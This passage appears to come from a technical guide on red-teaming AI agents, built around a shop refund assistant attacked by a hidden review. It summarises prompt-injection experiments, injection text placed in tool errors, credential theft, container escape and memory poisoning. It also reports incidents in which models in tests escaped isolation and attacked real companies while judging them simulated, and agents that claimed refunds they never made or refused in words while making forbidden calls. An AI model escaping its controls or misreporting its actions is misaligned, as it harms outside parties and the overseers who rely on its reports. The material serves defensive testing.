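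Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a second mistake. Its engineers invented a target company whose name matched a real domain, and their background check missed the match. Irregular now wants to recheck such names before each run, because someone can register a matching domain after the engineers finish the test. OpenAI (2026) reported both mistakes in Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models.

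Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had also reached an outside system after Irregular accidentally allowed internet access. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) cites The Wall Street Journal for Irregular's role and reports that Google said the companies suffered no damage.

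Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, so a short trial run would probably have missed them. Outside complaints may not reveal the problem either, because the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything.

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had a different cause. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how models in an internal evaluation got around controls meant to isolate them, even though the environment had no direct internet access. When testers draw the boundary of an environment, they also have to include every internal service it can reach, since one of them may have its own route to the internet.

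Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Teams that decide in advance which alerts end a run would rely less on the judgement of whoever is on duty.

Testers sometimes want an internet connection. UK AISI turned it on in its own tests so that models would work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Some agents then acted against real people and services. According to OpenAI, the agents knew which test networks they could attack but had no explicit rules for using the internet. By October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned evaluations, and the institute was resuming most of its testing.

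Months after a test, someone may discover a fault like these. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, raises the question of whether the tester could then tell a customer which runs the fault affected. The shop can prepare by saving the network settings, tool replacements and account permissions with each set of results.

### Models that recognise a test

Replacements can also distort a result by looking fake. Models sometimes detect signs of a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. If the refund assistant follows the rules more carefully when the customer's name is "Test User 7", the measured attack success rate will be too low.

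In Anthropic's incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a simulation. In all four runs with Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but it continued each time. In two of the runs, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Only an internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped after finding evidence that its target was real.

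Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from these cases, which were not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks, and their prompts described the environment as a simulation, which a shop's system prompt wouldn't do. There were no matching runs in a more realistic setting, so we can't estimate from these cases how much realism changes a model's behaviour. They are better evidence that a model's guess about its surroundings can depend on a detail as trivial as a date.

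Red Hat claims that an agent tested with MiDojo does not detect the test. Interception removes many signs of a simulation, because the orders and most of the reviews are real. But the hostile review and the refund confirmation are fake, and either could reveal the test.

The shop can measure the effect on its own assistant. It runs the hidden-review probe 200 times with obviously artificial customer data and 200 times with realistic customer data, keeping the model, tools and attack the same. If the assistant requests a refund in 8 runs with the artificial data and 22 with the realistic data, the artificial data hid much of the problem, and the shop should use the realistic data from then on. The model's written reasoning may reveal which details looked suspicious, though a model can also react to a detail without mentioning it.

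Some safety measures make a test easier to recognise. An email address ending in `.example` can't belong to a stranger, because internet naming rules reserve that ending, but it looks artificial. The shop can instead buy an ordinary-looking domain for its test customers and keep control of it while the tests run.

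## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

When a run ends, the tester may have three kinds of evidence: the text of the assistant's reply, the trace, and the application's final state, such as the order record and payment account. These can contradict each other.

### When the reply is wrong about the refund

Suppose the assistant reads the hidden review and tells the customer, "I've refunded your kettle. The $40 will reach your card in three days." The trace shows that the delivery-date check rejected the refund call, and no money has left the payment account. A scorer that reads only the reply would wrongly report a $40 loss.

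In another run, the assistant replies, "I'm sorry, but we can't refund purchases more than 30 days after delivery." The trace shows that the model had already called the refund tool, and the balance of the payment account has fallen by $40. The same scorer would count this run as a successful defence.

Agents often claim success falsely even when nobody is attacking them. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by models from eight families. The benchmark checks whether the final database matches the one the task should produce. In the retail tasks, 895 runs failed this check, and in 47% of those the agent's closing message claimed an action that hadn't happened. The figure was 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result.

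Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured the opposite mismatch, in which a model refuses in words but makes the forbidden tool call. They gave six models requests for protected data, such as patient records. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message 266 times, and in 211 of those runs (79%) it had also made a forbidden call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of the runs where it refused. These were attempted calls to mock tools, so a real permission check might have stopped some of them. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same pattern in smaller open models, which made the call and then declined the request.

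Checking a trace only for the right calls can also give the wrong result. In a run from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a purchase earned 155 loyalty points and the assistant correctly reported 155, but it had repeated the checkout, so the customer's balance was 310. The checks on its reply and tool calls passed, and only the check of the final state caught the error.

*VAmoS Bench* (2026) points out that a final database snapshot can't show whether an agent disclosed protected information or reached the right result by a prohibited route. If the refund assistant discloses another customer's address, for example, the shop's records don't change. The tester should therefore choose evidence that suits the violation: the payment record for a refund, the replies and outgoing messages for a leak, and the trace for a refund attempt that the harness blocked.

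### String detectors

A string detector searches the output for listed words, phrases or patterns. It takes little compute, gives the same result every time for the same output and works well for exact text, such as a marker planted in a database. But it ignores how the assistant uses the words, so a detector that searches for "$40 refund" also matches "I can't give you a $40 refund".

*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a run in which most of the many reported jailbreaks were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that the default detectors in most tools flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. At those rates, if 5 of 100 attacks succeed, the detector reports about 33 successes, of which 4 or 5 are real.

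### Model judges

A judge can recognise a promise or a leak in any wording, but it may accept a confident claim without checking it. Advani tested five judge models with several prompts on a sample of the customer-service runs, asking whether the agent had completed its task. He scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even when its prompt included the full task specification. Confident closing language made the judges more inclined to believe that the task was complete, whether or not it was.

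A judge needs a precise criterion. *AgentRedBench* (2026) defines success in each test scenario as something observable, such as an email to a particular address, and gives the judge that description word for word. The shop's judge should look for "a refund call for the 60-day-old order that returned a success message", which is much easier to apply than "unsafe behaviour".

Testers can also use a judge only for the cases that need one. *ACEA* (2026) lets the tester declare evidence markers in advance. If a marker decides the outcome, ACEA skips the judge and records the matched marker so that anyone can check the verdict. When the judge's answer is unreadable, ACEA substitutes conservative default scores so that the run can continue. For the shop, it would be better to mark such a case as unscored, because a default score looks like a real verdict in the final count.

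### Oracles

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses an oracle that compares the final database with the expected one for 507 business tasks, including retail returns. It accepts any sequence of steps that produces the expected database. This catches a refund on the wrong order or an ineligible refund, whatever the agent wrote to the customer. In 30 of the tasks, the benchmark also checks the reply for requirements that the database can't show.

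An oracle typically fails by checking for something slightly different from what the tester intended. If the shop's oracle checks for orders marked "refunded", it misses an attack that obtains store credit or a refund still in a queue. It may also count a refund from an earlier run.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested their own rules on 3,887 runs with legitimate requests, and the rules flagged a forbidden call in 147 of them (3.8%). DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 92 of these. In one, the model was asked to check a single setting but fetched that setting and then the entire configuration, which triggered the rule against exposing secrets. The shop can likewise test its oracle on legitimate refund requests. It should also make a forbidden refund by hand and confirm that the oracle detects it.

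### How often automated scorers are wrong

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated scorers on the same replies to requests for harmful content. The replies came from two older open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under an attack that appends an optimised string to each request. One researcher labelled all 1,040 replies and counted 48 successes, an attack success rate of 4.6%. Four of the scorers made the following errors (the last column follows from the error counts):

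| Scorer | Missed successes (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation was the worst of the four scorers, but its total came closest to the human rate because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. A tester who compares only the totals could easily choose it. It flagged 58 replies, of which the researcher had counted only 13 as successes. Many of the others were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

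A GPT-4o judge that had written criteria and gave a yes-or-no answer matched the human labels best. For judges that give a score, the cut-off greatly affects the attack success rate. With one judge that rated replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 counted as success but 1.3% when only a 5 did.

Comparing models with the same scorer can still give misleading results. The attack worked about equally well on Llama-2 (4.2%) and Llama-3 (5.0%) according to the human labels. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, so the two scorers ranked the models' vulnerability in opposite orders. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains more generally that if a judge's error rates differ between two systems, part of the difference in their reported ASRs comes from the judge.

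Wan and colleagues had only one annotator, and deciding whether text is harmful takes more judgement than deciding whether a refund went through, so their counts are at best a rough guide for the shop.

The effect of judge errors also depends on how often attacks really succeed. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compares its judge with human labels on 279 samples. The judge wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless replies, a false-positive rate α of 9.6%, and missed 18 of 122 violations, a false-negative rate β of 14.8%. The expected result is:

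observed ASR = (1 − β) × true ASR + α × (1 − true ASR)

If 5% of attacks really succeed, this judge reports about 13%, because it misjudges some of the many harmless replies. If 60% succeed, it reports about 55%. The shop could label a sample of its own runs, estimate α and β, and solve the formula for the true rate. The sample has to include runs that the judge counted as safe, or the shop can't estimate how often the judge misses a successful attack.

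*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. People labelled 6,642 replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful, and by the paper's counts they agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance on average. The first judge had already removed most of the obvious refusals, so these results don't show that judges get half of an ordinary run wrong. Majority vote is still a risky way to settle doubtful cases, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

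Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and the runner tries each attack up to 50 times, stopping at the first reported success. If the errors are independent, an attack that never works still has about a 40% chance of being counted as a success. A person should read the flagged reply before anyone acts on it.

Judges that read execution evidence have done better in small audits. In *SynChain* (2026), people checked 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 96, and the other four were false alarms. *TAMAS* (2025) reports an average F1 score of 89% on 140 labelled logs, where F1 accounts for both misses and false alarms. The score was 100% for direct and indirect prompt injection but 75% for attacks involving agents that contradict each other. Because the tasks differ so much from those in the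 other studies, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the execution evidence.

### GreyZone

A testing service can misreport whether its attacks succeeded. When it finds nothing, the application may be secure or the attacks may be weak. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for evaluating these services. It has 46 attack scenarios across 10 independently developed open-source applications, including a coding agent, an email assistant, a trading agent and a banking assistant. Each scenario specifies the starting state, the security policy, the attacker's goal and access, and an oracle that determines whether the attack succeeded.

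The applications run locally with their own workflows and permission checks, although simulated services replace some outside systems. Adapters connect four testing tools: Promptfoo, PyRIT, Dreadnode and DeepTeam. In one scenario, which closely resembles the hidden review, an attacker posing as a third-party seller posts a product review. A customer's shopping agent then reads the reviews and summarises her recent orders, and the oracle searches the agent's outgoing emails for her real data. In another scenario, the oracle checks for payments newly marked as refunded during a task that didn't authorise any refunds.

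The oracles read records using access that neither the attacker nor the agent has. They capture the state of the records before the attack takes effect, so older entries don't count. GreyZone stores the testing service's own verdict separately.

Zhou and colleagues have so far reported two cases, both using Promptfoo's version of Crescendo, the gradual multi-turn strategy. The first targeted Letta Code, a coding agent that answers requests in a project's issue thread. Promptfoo posted as a collaborator to try to get the agent to include a real credential in a reply.

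The agent refused to post the key. After the fourth message, it agreed to use the key in a login test and reported that the server had rejected it. In the fifth message, the attacker cited that rejection to ask for the full request header, which the agent withheld because it contained the key. None of the agent's replies to the ten permitted messages contained a protected credential, so the oracle classified the attack as unsuccessful. The agent's first reply included part of a hash of the key, but the scenario counted only an actual credential value as disclosure.

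The second target was Clawith, a workplace platform with several agents. One agent, Morty, served ordinary staff, while a private agent, Meeseeks, held a management-only memo about a company acquisition. The attacker could write to Morty but not Meeseeks. Morty refused at first. In the fourth message, the attacker claimed a project lead had given approval, and Morty accepted this without checking. The fifth and last permitted message told Morty to contact Meeseeks directly.

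Morty asked Meeseeks for the information without mentioning who wanted it. Meeseeks returned the bid ceiling, the contact and the deadline, and Morty posted all three to the group. The oracle matched them to the memo, and the message records between the two agents confirmed where they came from. The group reply alone wouldn't have shown whether Morty had made the details up.

The paper doesn't report Promptfoo's own verdict for either case, so we don't know whether Promptfoo agreed with the oracles. Zhou and colleagues call the two cases preliminary. One episode per application is too few to establish Promptfoo's success rate or to compare Promptfoo with the other three tools.

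### Four outcomes and two success rates

A plain pass or fail mixes up resistance with faults in the test. The shop can use four outcomes instead:

| Outcome | Meaning for the hidden review |
|---|---|
| Verified violation | The payment record shows a new refund on the 60-day-old order |
| No violation observed | The review reached the model, the run finished, and complete records show no refund |
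| Attack not delivered | The review never reached the model, for example because the assistant didn't search the reviews |
| Run failed | The run crashed or timed out, or its records are too incomplete to settle the outcome |

The tester should check the payment record first. If the application issued the refund and then crashed, the run is still a verified violation because the shop lost the money. An attack that the shop's own filter blocked belongs under "no violation observed", with a note naming the filter. That result covers only the attack the tester tried. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also separates refusals from attempts that failed during execution, which helps its attack program select what to change next.

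Suppose the shop makes 100 runs. Ten end in a verified refund, 50 show no violation, 30 never deliver the review, and 10 crash with their outcome unknown. The attack success rate is 10% if all runs are counted, but 16.7% (10 ÷ 60) if only the 60 valid runs are counted.

The 60 valid runs are the right denominator for measuring how well the assistant resists a hostile review it has read, for instance when comparing two system prompts. If a new prompt makes the assistant search the reviews less often, the attack success rate over all runs falls even though the assistant is no better at resisting hostile reviews. MiDojo's delivery check removes undelivered attacks for this reason.

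To estimate how often a customer's question would lead to a forbidden refund, the shop should divide by all 100 runs if the missed deliveries and crashes would also happen in production. For example, the assistant may sometimes fail to search the reviews in production too, but an expired test login would affect only the test. If the test machine caused the 10 crashes, the shop should leave them out and report 10 of 90, or 11.1%.

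Leaving out crashed runs can understate the success rate if successful attacks are more likely to cause crashes. If every crashed run had delivered the review and would have ended in a refund, the rate among delivered attacks would be 20 of 70, or 28.6%. Cartagena and Teixeira excluded 76 failed runs out of 17,496, too few to matter much. In the shop's test, 10 of 100 runs crashed, so the shop should look for the cause and publish all four counts.

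The report should also state whether its success rate counts attempts or goals. Many published rates count a goal as achieved if any attempt works, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* shows how much this can matter. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The paper criticises a comparison between a method with 392 attempts per goal and a reported success rate of 89%, and another with one attempt per goal and a reported rate of 31%.

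### Evidence at each level

| Level | Reply | Trace | Application state |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | Yes | Only the tool calls that the model proposes | None |
| Live endpoint | Yes | Only if the owner grants access | What the test account can see, or more if the owner grants it |
| In-process | Yes | Yes, if the tester records it | Yes, though often the state of a stub |

Even in a prompt-only test, proposed tool calls are worth scoring separately from the reply. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat refusals with tool calls across 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its behaviour with tools. In the worst cases, chat and tool behaviour differed on 66% of the requests that the model had refused in chat.

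In-process tests can supply all three kinds of evidence, but a stub's record doesn't prove that the real payment service would have paid.

The owner of an endpoint can give the tester read-only access to traces, refund records or both. A unique session ID for each probe lets the tester match these records to the right attack. A second check a few minutes later catches refunds that were still queued during the first. The tester can also separate access as GreyZone does, by giving these records to the scorer but not to the attack generator.

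If the shop doesn't want an outside tester to read its payment records, its own staff can run the oracle. The tester sends them a list of session IDs and order numbers, and they return a yes or no for each.

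## How much results change from one level to another

The hidden review has to get through several steps before the shop loses money. It must reach the model, the model must act on it by calling the refund tool, the call must work, and nothing may block it. The chance of a forbidden refund is the product of the chances at each step, where each chance assumes that the attack got through the steps before it:

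P(refund) = P(review delivered) × P(refund call, given delivery) × P(refund goes through, given the call)

The last factor combines execution and blocking, because a malformed call and a rejected call both leave the money where it is.

Suppose the review search returns the hostile review in half of the conversations, and the model then calls the refund tool 60% of the time. The harness has a bug that skips the delivery-date check when the call gives "faulty item" as the reason, and 30% of the calls are valid and give that reason. The chance of a refund is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 9%. In a prompt-only test, the tester pastes the review in and the run ends at the refund call, so the attack success rate is 60%. Fixing the bug lowers the 9% to zero but leaves the prompt-only result at 60%.

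Running more of the application can raise the rate, even though no factor can exceed 1. The model's response depends on everything in its input, and a more realistic test changes that input, so the other factors may change too. For example, the 60% from a pasted review might be 90% when the review arrives through the real search tool, which would raise the overall rate to 13.5%.

### The same text in three places

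In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's response depends on where it reads hostile text. In the experiments, a coding agent has to diagnose or repair a failing test in a small to-do-list application. The attacker controls the application's backend, the server that answers the agent's requests, but can't change the agent's prompt, files or tools. When the agent's request fails, the backend returns an error message containing hostile instructions disguised as repair advice.

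The main experiment combined ten attacks, five models and four programming languages, with 15 trials of each combination. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). A trial counted as a success only if the agent carried out the action, such as sending a planted fake key to a particular address, rather than just describing it.

The researchers then took three of the attacks and gave two models exactly the same text in three different places:

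| Where the agent read the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document that existed before the run | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log of the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| The backend's reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each percentage comes from 45 trials. The task told the agent to inspect the relevant document or log, so the text reached the model every time. The whole difference therefore comes from what the agent did afterwards. The attack that steals an API key never worked from the document, but it worked in 93.3% of trials on both models when it came in the backend's reply.

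All three versions ran in the same harness, so they don't correspond to the three levels of testing. But a prompt-only tester has to choose where to put the hostile text, and someone who pasted this text in as a document would have found it nearly harmless. At the shop, the model might be more likely to follow hostile text in an error message from the courier's tracking service than the same text in a review, so the tester should try both.

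The wording may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers wrote the text as repair advice, which suits an error message but may look out of place in a document. An attacker who could write only to documents would choose different words.

### From a research harness to a product

These experiments used mini-swe-agent, a research harness that gave every model the same system prompt and tools. Fu and colleagues also ran the ten attacks against the commercial agents Codex and Claude Code, with the same models as before. Average success fell from 84.7% to 61.3% in Codex and from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code, but the fall was very uneven:

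| Attack | GPT-5.4-mini, research harness | GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | Sonnet 4.5, research harness | Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the IP address | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the agent's history | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Install an untrusted package | 100% | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Steal a login key | 93.3% | 93.3% | 100% | 60.0% |
| Collect local account details | 86.7% | 13.3% | 100% | 0% |
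| Loosen file permissions | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The attacks whose success rates fell the most were those that explicitly named sensitive commands or file locations. When the researchers reworded three of them in vaguer diagnostic language but kept the same goals, they regained much of their success. The success rate of the attack on file permissions rose from 0% to 46.7% in Codex and 40.0% in Claude Code. The rate for the attack on account details rose from 13.3% to 73.3% in Codex and from 0% to 40.0% in Claude Code.

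A tester who develops probes against one version of an application and runs them unchanged against another can therefore credit a defence when a probe fails only because it doesn't suit the second version. The experiment doesn't show which part of each product caused the fall, because Codex and Claude Code differ from the research harness in many ways.

One of the ten attacks could not happen in a test that makes a single model call. In this attack, the backend sends the agent instructions to keep rebuilding and retesting until it has made 100 attempts. The task used about 6,000 tokens on average without the attack and about 12 million when the attack succeeded. The research harness had no step limit, but a product with one would stop the loop sooner.

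Fu and colleagues also tried two defensive prompts. A general warning about misleading tool output left the attack success rate at 94.7% on Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% on GPT-5.4-mini. An explicit list of forbidden actions cut it to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate requests. The shop therefore needs to include honest refund requests in its harness tests as well as its prompt-only tests.

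### The same model in two products

Moving from the research harness to a product lowered both averages. Comparisons between two products show no such consistent direction.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on agents through "skills", which are packages of instructions and files for a particular kind of task. In each of the 155 cases, the user's request is harmless and the hostile material is in the skill or its supporting files. After each run, a program looks for evidence of the intended damage in what the run left behind.

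With the model GLM-5.1, the attack success rate was 50.3% in Codex and 33.5% in Claude Code. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were almost the same, at 33.5% in Codex and 34.2% in Claude Code. Someone who had tested only GLM-5.1 would therefore have concluded that Claude Code was much safer. The rate also varied by model within Claude Code, from 15.5% with Opus 4.6 to 34.2% with MiniMax-M2.7.

MiniMax-M2.7 completed 17.4% of the ordinary tasks in Codex, compared with 36.1% for GLM-5.1. Its attack success rate may therefore be lower partly because it often fails to finish tasks, including those in the attacks.

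In a further test on 60 cases, Jin and colleagues removed the supporting files and kept the parts of the attack they could express in the skill's text. The success rate dropped sharply where a file had done something text couldn't, such as changing how a program ran, and dropped less where the file had only carried or reinforced the message. A prompt-only test has the same limitation because it can include an attack's text but not a file that the agent would execute.

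Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, replayed published attacks from three benchmarks with three models in both products. These are the results for two of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard (90 cases) | MiniMax-M2.7 | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| | Kimi-K2.6 | 62.2% | 36.7% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| DTap (98 cases) | MiniMax-M2.7 | 53.1% | 16.3% |
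| | Kimi-K2.6 | 36.7% | 58.2% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.1% | 36.7% |

On DTap, moving from Claude Code to Codex cut the attack success rate for MiniMax-M2.7 by more than two thirds and raised it for Kimi-K2.6 by more than half. The third benchmark, AgentDyn, has too few cases here to add much. Kimi-K2.6's rates of 1.8% and 3.6% there represent one and two successful attacks.

Each case got a single attempt, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. But chance can't easily explain the gap for MiniMax-M2.7 on DTap, where 52 of 98 attacks succeeded in one harness and 16 of 98 in another. A tester who knows a model's attack success rate in one harness therefore can't apply a fixed correction to predict it in another.

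The paper mainly describes a system that searches for attacks and records why each one works, what condition it needs and what observation would disprove the explanation. According to one record, an attack worked because an agent accepted a claim of ownership as permission for a privileged action. The attack needs an action with no independent authorisation check, and observing an agent verify the ownership would disprove the explanation.

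These records were somewhat less effective when moved between products. Attacks built in Codex from records made in Claude Code succeeded 37.7% of the time, 6.2 percentage points less than attacks built from Codex's own records. In the other direction, the success rate was 9.2 points lower. If the shop develops its attacks in-process and the success rate falls at the endpoint, it should let the attack generator adapt there before crediting the gateway. Recording the condition each attack needs also makes a failure easier to interpret, since the tester can check whether that condition is present at the endpoint.

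### Taking away the model's refusals

Belio's test of an OpenClaw agent for Red Hat kept the model fixed and changed only the controls around it. He first looked for a model that would cooperate with the attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack prompt. With either of them, all three configurations would probably have had an attack success rate of zero, so he would have learned nothing about the controls.

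He instead used a version of the open model Qwen3.5 that had been modified to remove its tendency to refuse. This sets the model's factor in the chain close to 1, so the results measure the steps after it. A canned refund call isolates the shop's delivery-date check in much the same way, but a real model can also read an error message and try another approach.

In the first configuration, the agent had no protective controls. In the second, its tools ran in a separate container without credentials, and network rules blocked all outgoing traffic except domain name (DNS) lookups. The third added a classifier that screened incoming text for prompt injection. The success rates were:

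| Attack category | No controls | Separate container and network rules | Classifier added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Taking over the cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded instructions | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Escaping the container | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Poisoning the agent's memory | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

Many attacks failed even with no controls and a model that never refused. A model that complies with an attack still has to find a command that works.

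The separate container prevented credential theft because it held no credentials. None of the controls reliably stopped attacks that write hostile instructions into the agent's memory, because the agent is supposed to update its memory.

Attacks on memory succeeded more often after Belio added the classifier, rising from 17% to 33% for one set of prompts and from 25% to 50% for another. This is only weak evidence that the classifier made things worse, because the 91 prompts for each configuration covered 15 probes. With about six prompts per probe, a single extra success can raise a rate by 17 points. The 0% rates are similarly uncertain, except where something like the missing credentials explains them.

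Belio also found that the network rules allowed DNS lookups to any server, and he used such lookups to send the contents of a file out of the container. The fault was in that cluster's configuration, so a tester who had only the system prompt, or who ran the same agent code on a laptop, wouldn't have found it.

### When the agent is too clumsy to be dangerous

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is bad at carrying out tasks. Yang and Hu (2026) separate the two explanations in *The Agent in the Middle*, which has the closest design here to a test at several levels. They attacked each of 44 known vulnerabilities in 12 families of web applications in three ways. First they used the original attack on the application. Then a script made the attack through a set of tools built for AI agents. Finally, an agent received the attacker's request and used the same tools. The application,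 its starting data and the oracle that checked for damage stayed the same throughout.

With one tool for each ordinary workflow, the script succeeded in 40 of the 44 cases. The other four needed an operation or input that the tools didn't support. Claude Code and Codex also succeeded in 40, so having an agent call the tools prevented none of the attacks.

A third agent, Grok Build, succeeded in 38 of the 40 cases. It failed the other two because it made malformed calls or gave up partway through a long procedure. None of the agents failed a case by refusing. Grok Build also completed only 76% of harmless task attempts, compared with 82% for Claude Code, and doubling its limits on time, tokens and tool calls let it succeed in one of the two failed attacks. The attack rates alone would have made Grok Build look slightly safer, although a more reliable version might succeed in all 40.

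In one case, the agent completed an attack that would have failed if it had followed only the attacker's instructions. crAPI, a practice application, has a flaw that lets customers get a refund without returning the item. The attacker's request mentioned only the final submission, but the agent first looked up the order and started a return, and the application then credited the money. When Yang and Hu replayed the submission alone, no credit appeared. Similarly, a tester at the shop who calls the refund tool directly with incomplete details could see the call fail where a capable assistant would get the refund.

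Tool design affected the results far more than the choice of agent did. When the tools exposed each documented operation separately, Claude Code succeeded in 42 of the 44 cases. When it could only send a written query to a single tool, it succeeded in 17. But the single tool supported only 46% of the legitimate workflows, compared with 92% for the separate operations, so much of its apparent safety came from its more limited functionality.

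In the agents' figures, a case counts as a success if any of several attempts worked. The attacker here is also the user, and the results provide little evidence about hidden reviews.

### Faults in the code around the model

Some failures occur without an attacker or a weakness in the model. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the Grok team's explanation that an update to code upstream of the bot had brought back old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. In the same statement, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the team said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

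If the company's own account is right, tests of the model alone would have missed the fault, and so would tests of the system prompt that the developers believed was in use. An in-process test that assembled its prompt with the updated code could have exposed the fault before release, as could an endpoint test on a staging copy that had the update.

The Grok team also began publishing the system prompt. Outsiders can now test that text by itself, but a published prompt may leave out instructions that other code adds later.

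Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults even further from the application. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. On Amazon's cloud service, it never affected more than 0.18% of requests to that model. An in-process test that reached the model through Amazon could therefore have missed a problem that was common on Anthropic's own service.

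An endpoint test could also have missed the routing error. If 0.8% of requests are affected, a run of 100 independent requests has only a 55% chance of including one, and a single odd answer is easy to ignore. The requests weren't independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a long conversation could run almost entirely on the wrong server or never reach it.

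Another bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's choices. Whether it appeared depended on unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so replaying a recorded request may not reproduce a real failure.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company planned more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The postmortem covers answer quality and gives no attack success rates, so the bugs' effect on Claude's resistance to attacks is unknown. EchoLeak is clearer evidence that components outside the model can determine whether an attack succeeds.

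### The missing comparison

None of these studies runs one set of probes against the system prompt, the endpoint and the in-process code of the same deployed application. Fu and colleagues change the position of the text and then the harness, Mao and colleagues compare two products, and Yang and Hu use known web vulnerabilities. GreyZone runs whole applications, but only as local copies. We therefore still don't know how much results differ between the three levels, and the difference may well vary between applications.

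The shop could measure the gap for its own assistant by using the same hidden review, customer question, model version and settings at each level. It would record separately whether the review reaches the model, whether the model calls the refund tool and whether the refund goes through. Suppose that, when the review reaches the model, the model calls the refund tool in 60% of runs with the copied prompt and 90% of in-process runs. The application is then adding something that makes the model more compliant, and the developer can look for it by comparing the recorded model requests. If the rate of refund calls is the same in-process and at the endpoint but fewer refunds go through at the endpoint, the cause is probably in the production checks or the payment service.

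The shop should run the comparison twice. The first round uses identical probes at every level, so any change in the result comes from the application or from chance. In the second round, the attack generator adapts its probes at each level, with the same number of attempts. If an attack fails at the endpoint in the first round but succeeds in the second, the deployed service already had the weakness, but the original wording didn't expose it.

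## Coverage, cost and number of runs

Comparing all three levels takes many runs, and even a thorough comparison covers only the attacks the testers thought to include. They have to decide which attacks to try, how many times to repeat each one and when to run them again.

### Three meanings of coverage

When a team reports 90% coverage, it may mean the share of attack types it tried, of the application's code it ran, or of the tool and permission paths it reached, and these figures can differ widely. If the shop sends 500 kinds of jailbreak to a copy of its system prompt, it covers many attack types but never runs the delivery-date check. A single legitimate refund request in an in-process test runs most of the code but covers no attack types.

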